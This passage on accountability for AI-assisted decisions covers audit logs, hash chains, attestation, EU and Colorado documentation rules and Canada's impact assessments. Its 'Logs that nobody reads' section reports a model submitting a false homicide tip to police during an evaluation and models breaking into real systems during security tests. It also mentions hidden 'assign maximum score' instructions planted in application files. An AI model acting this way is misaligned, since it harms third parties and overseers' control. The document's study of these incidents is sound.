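Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to avoid relying on its own account of its decisions. They can find internal patterns that correspond to a concept, such as a person's nationality, then weaken or strengthen a pattern and observe whether the output changes. This can help test a specific suspicion about a single decision. If suppressing the pattern for nationality lowers an applicant's risk rating, nationality probably influenced the rating, even if it isn't among the model's written reasons.

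These methods can't yet produce a complete, checked list of the reasons for one decision. When Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps behind individual answers in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts were partial. If researchers find no pattern for nationality, the model may still have used it, because the information may be spread across patterns that nobody has identified. Somebody would have to simplify even a complete description of the internal steps for the applicant, and they would face the same choices as with Shapley values, including whom to compare her with and which reasons to leave out.

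Most landlords couldn't use these methods anyway, because they rent access to a language model over the internet and never see its internal workings. They can still rerun an application with one fact changed, but they can learn about the original decision this way only if they have the exact documents, instructions and model version they used to make it.

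## Audit trails: recording a decision so that it can be checked

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of the inputs, system version, outputs and human actions behind a decision, from which somebody can later reconstruct it. The landlord needs one to rerun a past decision. For the doubled deposit, the trail would need seven entries.

| What the landlord stores | In the rental case | What nobody can answer without it |
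|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Her rental history and credit score as the software received them on 3 June, and who supplied each | Did somebody else's missed payment count against her, and which company put it in the file? |
| System version and settings | Version 3.1, default settings | Would the same software still give her an 82? |
| Output | 82 out of 100 for risk of missed rent | Did the software produce the score in her letter, or did somebody mistype it? |
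| Threshold | Double the deposit at 70 or more | Did the landlord use the same cutoff for her as for everyone else that week? |
| What the reviewer saw and did | An employee opened the score for six seconds and never opened her bank statements | Did a person weigh the evidence or just approve the result? |
| Final decision | Two months' rent instead of one | Did the landlord follow the score or depart from it? |
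| Notice sent | The full text and the date | Did she get the real reasons, and on time? |

The landlord needs to keep a copy of the data as the software received them, because the source can change. Suppose the log contains only the words "credit report from Bureau X", and the applicant gets the bureau to delete the false payment in July. If the landlord then reruns the software, the score comes out at 64, and nothing in the landlord's files explains the original 82. The applicant would have destroyed her own evidence by correcting her file.

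The threshold is also easy to lose, because it may be just a number in a settings menu. If an employee changes it from 80 to 70 and the software overwrites the old value, the landlord can't show which threshold applied on 3 June.

The reviewer's entry matters most in Colorado, where a landlord may have to prove that its employee reviewed the case independently. A viewing time of six seconds is good evidence that the employee wasn't paying attention, though a long one doesn't prove that they were. If the applicant asks for a human review, the attorney general's August draft would also require the landlord to document the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence considered, the result and a written justification, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

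Software records only what its programmers set it to record. Someone has to choose what to log before the first applicant arrives, because the landlord can't log a decision after making it.

### What the law requires, and for how long

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what the logging duties now contain.

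Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the developer and deployer monitor it. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

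There is no such list for tenant scores, so a developer could try to argue that a log of errors and crashes is enough. The automatic log may also miss part of the decision, because the landlord may set its cutoff, choose the deposit and write the letter outside the scoring software.

Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep the records needed to show that they complied with the act, but it doesn't require automatic logging. Oddly, a developer's records "include" version identifiers and changelogs, while a deployer's records "may include" them.

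| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Developers keep automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers keep automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Developers keep technical documentation | Ten years from the system's release |
| Colorado, deployers | Compliance records | Three years from the decision |
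| Colorado, developers | Compliance records, including versions and changelogs | Three years from the creation of the record |

Six months is a short time to keep a log if someone may want to dispute the decision. Suppose a European landlord uses software to score an applicant, doubles her deposit on 10 January 2028 and deletes the log on 11 July. In September, a tenants' adviser compares several letters and notices that the landlord seems to treat one group worse. The applicant asks for an explanation, but the landlord can no longer reconstruct her score. A regulator could still read how the developer designed and tested the software, because the developer must keep those documents for ten years, but it couldn't find out how the software scored her.

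Legal disputes usually take much longer than this. In France, a worker who discovers discrimination has five years to claim compensation. CK's dispute with the Austrian credit assessment company lasted more than five years.

Six months is only a minimum. The AI Act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and other laws can change it. An applicant could argue that the records behind a tenant score should be kept at least until the deadline for tenants to complain has passed. This reading is sensible, but until a court or regulator adopts it, a landlord who wants to delete the records early can cite the six-month minimum.

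Colorado's three-year retention period fits better, since the federal Fair Housing Act gives people two years to sue over housing discrimination. But the developer's period starts when it creates the record. A developer that wrote a changelog in January 2027 could delete it in January 2030, even if a landlord had used that version to set a deposit in December 2029. The landlord would have to keep its own records of that deposit until the end of 2032, but the developer's account of how the version worked could already be gone.

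A better rule would require both companies to keep the log until the deadline for complaints has passed, and to stop deleting records as soon as someone complains. American courts already expect parties to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit, but routine deletion may have removed it by then. Longer retention reduces applicants' privacy, because a full log is a detailed file on everyone who applied.

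### How a hash chain reveals changes

The landlord keeps the log and may later have a reason to change it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017), a law review article about checking automated decisions, points out that logs are ordinary computer files, which people can easily rewrite to show events that never happened. Intruders do this to hide break-ins. Organisations therefore often restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate machine.

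A hash can make changes to a record detectable. It is a short string of characters that a public mathematical procedure calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good procedure, nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. The landlord's log for 3 June might contain these three records (the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones):

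| Record | Contents | Hash of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software gave a score of 82. Previous hash: none | a41f |
| 2 | An employee viewed the file for 6 seconds. Previous hash: a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | The landlord doubled the deposit. Previous hash: 7c09 | e2d8 |

Now suppose the applicant sues, and the landlord changes "6 seconds" to "20 minutes".

1. The contents of record 2 are different, so its hash changes from 7c09 to 19b3.
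2. Record 3 still contains 7c09. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that records 2 and 3 no longer match.
3. To hide this, the landlord replaces 7c09 with 19b3 in record 3.
4. That changes the contents of record 3, so its own hash changes from e2d8 to, say, 5f60. If there were a fourth record, the landlord would have to alter that one too.

A computer can recalculate the chain in moments, so the chain protects nothing unless someone other than the landlord holds a recent hash. The landlord could send one to an outside timestamping service every night, or print e2d8 at the bottom of the applicant's letter. A court could then compare the letter with the log. If the landlord had rewritten record 2, the recalculated hash would not match e2d8.

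A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If the employee falsely recorded 20 minutes on the day, the chain will preserve the false entry. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. The landlord might run the score three times, log only the third result and still have an unbroken chain.

Comparing logs from different companies can reveal missing entries. If the developer charges for each score and the landlord logs only one of three runs, the developer's bills will still show all three. The landlord would then need the developer's help to hide the other two.

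### Proving that a rule was followed without publishing it

An unaltered log is still of limited use to an applicant who isn't allowed to see the rule behind her score. *Accountable Algorithms* accepts that organisations sometimes have good reasons for keeping rules secret. For example, a tax authority that published its warning signs of fraud would teach people how to avoid them. The article therefore proposes procedural regularity, a narrower goal than openness. Under it, everyone should know that the organisation applied the same rule to each person and didn't design it to disadvantage anyone in particular.

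The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In the rental case, it could go as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the landlord writes down its complete rule, including the model's parameters and the cutoff of 70. It adds a long random number and publishes the hash of the whole text.
2. When the applicant applies, the landlord runs the rule on her data and tells her the result.
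3. It also gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the envelope turns her data into that result.
4. She or her adviser checks the proof against the published hash, using public software.

The random number prevents people from guessing the cutoff. If the landlord hashed the cutoff alone, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which result matched the published hash.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He repeatedly puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Each time, a friend who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If the friend were guessing, the chance of getting 20 answers right in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers,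 the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Modern proofs use mathematics to do something similar for the steps of a computer program.

If the landlord secretly used a cutoff of 60 for an applicant it disliked, it couldn't produce a valid proof for her. It also couldn't produce one for a friend excused from the double deposit, but the friend would have no reason to ask for it. An inspector would therefore need to check the proofs for all applicants. Even then, the method wouldn't show that the score predicts missed rent or that 70 is a fair cutoff. It also wouldn't detect the false payment in her file, because it would only confirm that the file was processed correctly.

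These proofs would be manageable for a score with two inputs, but in April 2026 they still took far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026).

### Letting the hardware vouch for the software

Bicakci proposes a check that requires fewer resources, for public agencies that use language models to help score research grants. An agency doesn't want applicants to learn the scoring criteria, because they could then tailor their proposals to the model instead of proposing better research. But a rejected applicant may reasonably want evidence that the agency used the model and criteria it had approved.

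The design uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor can also sign a statement about the software it has loaded there, a procedure called remote attestation. The evaluation has five stages:

1. The agency records a hash of the applicant's original file. It strips out hidden text and other invisible content, which might contain instructions such as "assign maximum score", and records a hash of the cleaned version. It also lists anything suspicious it found.
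2. The processor calculates a combined hash of the model, scoring criteria, instructions and other software, and signs it.
3. An outside verifier compares this hash with a public list of approved versions, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy.
4. The model scores the proposal inside the sealed area. The processor signs the result together with the earlier hashes and a time from an outside service.
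5. The agency adds this signed bundle to a log in which anyone can detect later deletions or changes.

A human panel then makes the funding decision and records it separately. If the applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the approved model processed the file she submitted and that nobody changed the model's output afterwards. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agency's staff or its cloud company for this.

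The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to do it. Like a commitment, attestation proves nothing about the quality of the decision, since a biased model can run exactly as approved.

The signed bundle also doesn't seem to include a count of the runs, so an agency could have the model score the same proposal five times and log only the bundle it liked. The outside verifier could probably prevent this by issuing one numbered permission for each proposal. Bicakci's paper doesn't test the design on real proposals, and it leaves whoever builds the system to measure how much extra computing it needs.

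All this would be excessive for the landlord with six flats. It makes more sense for a large developer, which could build attestation into its scoring service once and offer it to every landlord.

### Hosted models that change

A landlord who uses a language model over the internet may not know which version it is. Providers often offer a general name that always leads to their latest model, alongside dated versions that stay the same for a while. If the log contains only the general name, the landlord may have used different models for two applicants a week apart without knowing it.

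Colorado's act helps a little by requiring developers to tell deployers about material updates, meaning those likely to affect a system's outputs in a way that matters for its intended use. But developers need only do this "within a reasonable time", which may be after the landlord has used the new version on several applicants. The duty also covers only systems marketed, configured, sold or licensed to influence consequential decisions, so a landlord that pastes applications into a general chatbot on its own initiative will probably get no notice.

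The landlord can protect itself by choosing a dated version of the model and recording its exact name. It can also score the same 20 invented applications every morning and store the results. If the scores suddenly shift, the model or something around it has probably changed. Neither precaution helps once the provider retires the old version, because the landlord can read the log but can't rerun the decision to test whether removing the missed payment would have changed the score.

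Decisions are even harder to check when a system keeps learning while in use. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that if a system updates itself after every decision, any description of its rule is out of date as soon as it is published. To reproduce a score, the landlord would need a copy of the model as it was when it produced that score, or every update up to that point, in order.

### Outputs that vary

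A language model can answer identical requests differently because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how the provider's servers group and process requests can change the result. Rerunning the request later therefore can't establish the original answer, so the 82 is lost if the landlord didn't save it.

Dishonest users can exploit this variation. *Accountable Algorithms* warns that someone can rerun a program with random elements until it produces the result they want, and that a computer can try thousands of times in minutes. An outsider who sees only the last result can't prove that the program was rerun, because it could have produced the same result the first time.

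An employee may need only a few runs to get the rating they want. Suppose a model rates an applicant at 70 or above in one run out of five. An employee who wants to charge her the double deposit and runs the model five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such rating (1 − 0.8⁵). The log must therefore include every run, with the time and the user's name. An honest landlord could run each application ten times and record all the scores. If they ranged from 61 to 84, the landlord would know that a cutoff of 70 is close to a coin toss for this applicant, which is a good reason not to rely on the score.

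### Agents that work across several companies

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, sending emails and filling in forms, without a person approving each step. Suppose a letting agency's AI agent asks a screening company's AI agent to check an applicant. The screening agent gets files from a credit bureau and a court records service and sends back a summary. The letting agency's AI agent reads the summary, rates the application and emails the applicant a deposit amount.

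Four companies now hold parts of the record. If the screening agent turned one missed payment into "repeated arrears", the letting agency's log will show only that it received those words. To find the mistake, an investigator needs the screening company's log and a way to match its entries to this applicant. The AI Act makes developers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months, but each can choose how much longer to keep them, so the screening company may delete its log before the others do.

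*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record called decision–action lineage. It runs from the source data through each inference and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry every time one agent hands work to another. For this to work across companies, the companies would need a shared reference number for each applicant's case. The sender and the receiver could also each log a hash of what passed between them. If the hashes match, the text didn't change on the way, and the investigator knows to look inside one of the companies. Attestation can't yet do this for a whole chain. Bicakci lists as an unsolved problem how to link the evidence from several stages without exposing each stage's secrets.

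People who build these systems want such records too. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 employees of a large technology company who had each built a tool in which several language-model agents work together. One wanted audit logs and traces that would let both developers and users follow the agents' messages step by step. Another thought that developers need this detail to find bugs, but that a summary serves ordinary users better. The second view seems right for the rental case, in which the applicant needs to know that "repeated arrears" is wrong and her adviser needs to know where it came from. The study covers one company and records what builders think they need, so it can't show whether their existing logs could settle a dispute.

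### Logs that nobody reads

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

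According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic called the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October. The model had sent it 81 days earlier, and the website had a record of it all that time, but nobody had a reason to look there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call, lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended action and reports that the cases the company found had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was partly because of the spam filter.

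People can miss an incident even when they are searching a log for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

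The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four serious incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about the number of incidents, although the company relied on one of its own models to judge the behaviour of others. The timing also suggests that legal minimums for keeping records may be too short. If Anthropic had kept its transcripts for only six months, it would have deleted the January incident before finding it.

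The AI Act requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system operates and report serious incidents, so they have to read some of their logs. A landlord could do this without anything like Anthropic's search, by having an employee check once a month how often reviewers departed from the score and how long they spent on each file. If the log showed 400 decisions, a typical viewing time of six seconds and no departures from the score, the landlord would know, before any applicant had to sue to find out, that there was no real human review.

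## Documentation from developer to deployer to regulator

A log can prove that the software gave the rental applicant a score of 82, but it can't show whether anyone had tested the software on tenants like her or whether the developer intended it for setting deposits. For that, a regulator needs documents that the developer wrote before the landlord bought the software.

Developers had no standard way of writing such documents until recently. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with even the simplest component, while people who shared data for training AI had no similar practice. They proposed "datasheets for datasets", which explain why and how someone collected the data and which uses to avoid. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models, the model card. *General-Purpose AI under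 the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) says a model card usually covers the model's design, training data, intended uses, test results (including results for different groups) and known ways of failing. Both documents were voluntary, but the EU and Colorado have since made parts of them compulsory for some systems.

### What the developer must write

Under Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and must keep it up to date. The developer writes it for regulators and, in a few cases, outside assessors. Annex IV of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduce with the 2026 amendments, lists what it must contain. For the rental score, the most useful items would be:

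- what the developer designed the score to optimise for, and what it assumed about the people the landlord would score;
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- how accurate the score is, overall and for particular groups;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- unintended outcomes that the developer could foresee, including discrimination;
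- every relevant change to the system since its release.

The first item matters because "missed rent" could mean a payment three days late or two months of unpaid rent, and the landlord can't tell which from the score. If the developer counted every late payment, the score would be high for people whose wages arrive just after the rent is due. A landlord who thinks an 82 predicts two months of arrears would then be doubling deposits for the wrong reason.

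The landlord has no general right to see this file. Instead, Article 13 requires the developer to give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, known and foreseeable risks, and how people should oversee the system. But the developer has to include results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and help with explaining or interpreting an output only "where applicable". A developer could decide that including group results wasn't appropriate, so the landlord might never see a weakness that the developer had recorded in the regulator's file.

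Many existing systems may escape these duties for years. When they start for uses such as credit scoring in December 2027, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that releases a tenant score in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to write the file. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

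Colorado requires less than the AI Act. The table compares what a landlord would receive under the Act and under the August draft rules published by the Colorado Department of Law.

| Subject | AI Act, instructions for use | Colorado, August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, and risks from foreseeable misuse | Types of decision the tool is for, and types it is not for |
| Performance | Expected accuracy and what could change it | Known limitations and risks; the draft doesn't mention accuracy figures |
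| Training data | Relevant information, when appropriate | Categories of data, in enough detail to be meaningful, including whether they are sensitive or biometric |
| Explaining an output | What the system can do to help, where applicable | Instructions for finding the main factors, which the developer "should" give as appropriate |
| Monitoring | How to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant | Methods the developer "should" give, including analysis of combined results |

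The word "known" weakens the Colorado version. A developer that has never compared its system's results for younger and older tenants has no known difference to disclose. The AI Act also covers foreseeable risks and requires developers to test their systems, so a developer can't avoid documenting a problem by not looking for it.

### Building on another company's model

The developer of a tenant score may not have built all of it. Suppose it bought access to a large language model, added instructions for reading rental applications, and sold the result to landlords. Information then has to pass through two companies before it reaches the landlord.

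Under the European arrangement Teichmann describes, the company behind the general model must document how it built and tested the model and give certain information to businesses that build on it. The rental developer uses that information in its own risk assessment and then writes documentation for the complete product. If it has trained the model further, the documentation for the modified model should focus on the changes and rely on the original company's documents for the rest. This avoids duplication, but an omission in the first document can pass through every later one. The Act requires the rental developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

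In Colorado, the August draft calls the rental developer a "midstream developer". This developer would have to make a reasonable effort to obtain all the documentation that the first company wrote under the act, and pass all of it on. The draft's example is an application built on language models from other companies. However, the act's developer duties don't cover a model sold only for general uses such as writing emails and code, so there may be no such documentation to obtain.

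In Europe, a landlord that uses a general chatbot to rate tenants legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose that the developer never intended. The landlord then has to write the technical documentation itself. The developer would normally have to help by supplying documents and describing known weaknesses, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A landlord with six flats could therefore have to give a regulator a detailed account of a model whose inner workings it has never seen, with no right under this rule to get that information from the developer. In practice, it would have to stop using the chatbot to rate tenants.

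### What the deployer adds

The developer can describe the tenant score, but only the landlord knows how they use it. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private landlord would have to write an assessment if the tenant score counts as an assessment of creditworthiness. A private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants generally wouldn't, even though hiring is also on the Act's high-risk list.

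The assessment has six parts. In the rental case, the landlord would have to describe:

1. how it uses the score when setting deposits;
2. how long and how often it plans to use it;
3. which groups of people the score is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. who oversees the software, and how;
6. what the landlord will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints.

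The landlord must then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. For the fourth part, the landlord has to rely on the developer's instructions, so if the developer left out results for younger tenants, the landlord may not realise that those tenants are at risk. The Act doesn't expressly require the landlord to justify its cutoff of 70, or to abandon the score if the assessment turns out badly.

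The 2026 amendments made the assessment easier to complete by letting a deployer refer to sections of its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The deployer could already reuse its own earlier assessments in similar cases, or one the developer had carried out. Reusing material saves a small landlord pointless work, but it also lets the landlord complete most of the form without thinking about the flats in question.

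The public will see some of these documents. Developers must register most high-risk systems in a largely public EU database, with a short description of the data each system uses and how it works. They must also upload the instructions for use, except for systems in areas such as policing and border control. These instructions could help the rental applicant more than anything else in the database. If they describe the score as a way to choose applications for a second look, her adviser can point out that deployers have to follow the instructions and that the landlord used the score to set deposits. But she would have to know the product's name, since private landlords don't have to register their use of a system. Public authorities must register their use, along with summaries of their impact assessments.

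### How much developers disclose now

The most detailed evidence on current disclosure concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports, and seven of the 13 scored companies supplied one. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

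The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. This matters to deployers because test scores overstate the ability of a model that has already seen the questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, adds that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

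The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers have since replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The harder indicators probably explain part of the fall, but are unlikely to explain all of it, since Amazon lost only 2 points while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once given. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

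The index counts only public information. A landlord or rental developer with a contract may receive more, and the EU's rules require some disclosures to business customers and regulators that never become public. Companies that mainly sell to businesses also had better results, including the three highest scores, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. No comparable index exists for developers of tenant scores, who are smaller and get much less attention from researchers and journalists.

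An earlier study covered a much wider range of developers. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported on 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Most of the cards described how the developer had trained the model, but fewer than one in five had a completed section on the model's limitations, which would help someone decide not to use it.

### Canada's impact assessment, step by step

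Canada has required federal agencies to assess automated decision systems since before the AI Act existed. An agency that plans to use software to make or support administrative decisions about people must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. It should do so at the start of the design stage and again before using the system.

Recent versions contain 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the agency is doing to reduce it. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its effects, and the data. For example, an agency must state whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and whether the algorithm is a trade secret or difficult to explain. The questions about reducing risk include whether the agency has tested its data for bias, whether people can challenge a decision,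 and whether the agency's records identify the person authorised to make it.

The scoring takes three steps:

1. The tool adds up the points for the risk answers and expresses them as a percentage of the maximum.
2. It adds up the mitigation points separately. If the agency has at least 80 per cent of the maximum, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score. Otherwise it takes off nothing.
3. The final score places the system in one of four levels, which determine the agency's duties.

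| Level | Score | Expected effects | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The software may decide alone; the agency explains common results in general terms |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The software may decide alone; the agency explains individual refusals and has at least one qualified expert review the system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, difficult to reverse | A person makes the final decision; the head of the department approves the system |
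| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A person makes the final decision; at least two experts review the system; the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, approves it |

The duties at levels III and IV include the explanations and expert review required at level II. Agencies must also publish the results of their assessments.

Suppose a federal agency wants to use a score like the landlord's to decide who gets a housing grant. The agency's answers to the risk questions come to 58 per cent, which is level III, so an official would have to make each final decision. If the agency then reports enough mitigation to reach the 80 per cent threshold, its risk score falls to about 49 per cent, which is level II, and the software may refuse applicants without anyone looking at their files.

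This is the scheme's main weakness, because an agency can avoid a real safeguard by describing other safeguards. The full discount also applies at a single threshold, so an agency just below it has a strong reason to find one more favourable answer. The agency fills in the questionnaire itself, and an outside expert reviews the system only from level II upwards.

The Canadian scheme still has an advantage over the EU's Article 27, which lets the deployer carry on as planned after writing its assessment. In Canada, the answers determine the system's impact level, which sets the requirements it must meet. A manager who learns at the design stage that a system falls in level III knows the budget must cover officials to make the decisions, and can still choose a simpler system or a less drastic use.

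### Public registers

A published assessment is useful only to people who know the system exists. Some governments therefore keep public registers of their AI systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki adopted them early, and Canada released its first federal register in November 2025.

Das and colleagues studied all 409 entries in the Canadian register, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They counted the answers in fields such as who uses a system, who built it and whether it is already running. They then sorted the written descriptions using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms, which covers the software's decision-making (its data, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its results are), the organisation around it (such as staffing, training and law), and the judgement left to officials. One researcher did the first round of sorting, and all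 four resolved disagreements through discussion. They didn't measure how often independent readers would agree on the sorting, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public. Many of the entries are for translation, search and summaries, but officials also use internal tools to assess members of the public. Officers at the border agency, for instance, use a name-matching tool on travellers. Someone who searched the register only for public-facing systems would miss it.

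About 24 per cent of the entries didn't specify what data the system used. Few gave details of how staff learned to interpret the results or recognise mistakes, and many didn't mention possible errors. In one entry, an employment agency describes software that checks identity documents automatically "when certain criteria are met", without listing the criteria or explaining what happens when a photograph is blurred. The register contained few signs of completed impact assessments. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, only 4 per cent of which had published assessments. That is very low, even though some of the tools probably didn't need one because the duty applies only to systems that help make administrative decisions.

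At least one important system seemed to be missing from the register. Canada's immigration department has used software called Chinook to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues couldn't find it under that name, so a refused student who searched for "Chinook" wouldn't find it either. It may appear under another name or fall outside the definition the government used.

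The study covers only what the government wrote about its systems, so some agencies may train their staff well without mentioning it. A few more required fields would fix many of the omissions. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard already has fields for how a tool fits into a decision, what human reviewers do, what training they need, and how people can appeal. As written, it addresses much of what Das and colleagues found missing in Canada.

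Britain has struggled to get departments to complete the records its standard calls for. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory for central departments. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. Departments have published more since. The requirement is government policy rather than statute, and no regulator can fine a department for a missing record. Canada's list is longer, but its entries contain less detail than the British standard requires.

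### Whether documentation produces accountability

Supporters of documentation hope that it will change decisions before anyone gets hurt. To complete Annex IV, someone at the rental developer has to write down what "missed rent" means and why. People in a meeting might agree on "bad tenants" without noticing that they each mean something different. A signed document makes that misunderstanding less likely.

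A small experiment that Karen Boyd reported in 2021 provides a little evidence for this. Twenty-three machine-learning engineers worked with a deliberately problematic data set while thinking aloud, and the 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. This doesn't prove that writing a datasheet improves a product, because the experiment tested the effect of reading one. The engineers could also have raised a concern and done nothing about it.

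Outside pressure can change what companies disclose. Before the 2024 transparency index, its researchers asked developers to submit reports and discussed the gaps with them. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal processes to do so. But only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 per cent in 2024. The large American developers ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that they want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies face little penalty if they stop cooperating with a university project, but a regulator can punish them for leaving out a compulsory document.

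The stronger argument for documentation is that it creates evidence. Suppose the developer's signed test report shows that the score wrongly flags 6 per cent of reliable tenants overall but 14 per cent of those under 25. If a young tenant later sues, the developer can't plausibly deny knowing about the disparity. If the instructions also warned landlords not to use the score for deposits, a landlord who did so can't blame the developer. In Bovens's terms, the forum can use the documents to ask specific questions and detect evasive answers more easily.

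Documentation works only if someone with power reads it. Because most developers assess their own high-risk systems under the AI Act, a regulator might never open the file unless somebody complains. A developer's lawyers know this and may advise engineers not to put doubts in writing. The file could then be complete but contain nothing useful to a claimant.

Documentation can also become a formality. A landlord might copy the developer's assessment, change the name at the top and send it to the authority. Das and colleagues warn that registers could become a "performative compliance exercise". An assessment that promises "appropriate measures" in every section is probably a formality. Readers can look for specific figures, named risks and decisions that changed as a result. For example, an assessment is probably genuine if it reports a 14 per cent error rate for young tenants and explains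 that the landlord therefore dropped the deposit rule for them.

### When the developer withholds how the score works

The landlord still has to answer the applicant, even if the developer has supplied only a login and a price list. It can explain its own conduct, including what it paid for, why it chose 70 and what its employee did, but it can only partly explain the score.

| The applicant's question | What the landlord can answer without the developer |
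|---|---|
| What happened? | She scored 82, the cutoff is 70, and the landlord doubled her deposit |
| Which data did the software use? | The data the landlord entered, but not what the software collected elsewhere |
| What does an 82 mean? | Only what the landlord can estimate from its own past tenants |
| Which fact counted most? | Nothing reliable, unless it can rerun the software with altered data |
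| Does the score work for people like me? | Usually nothing |

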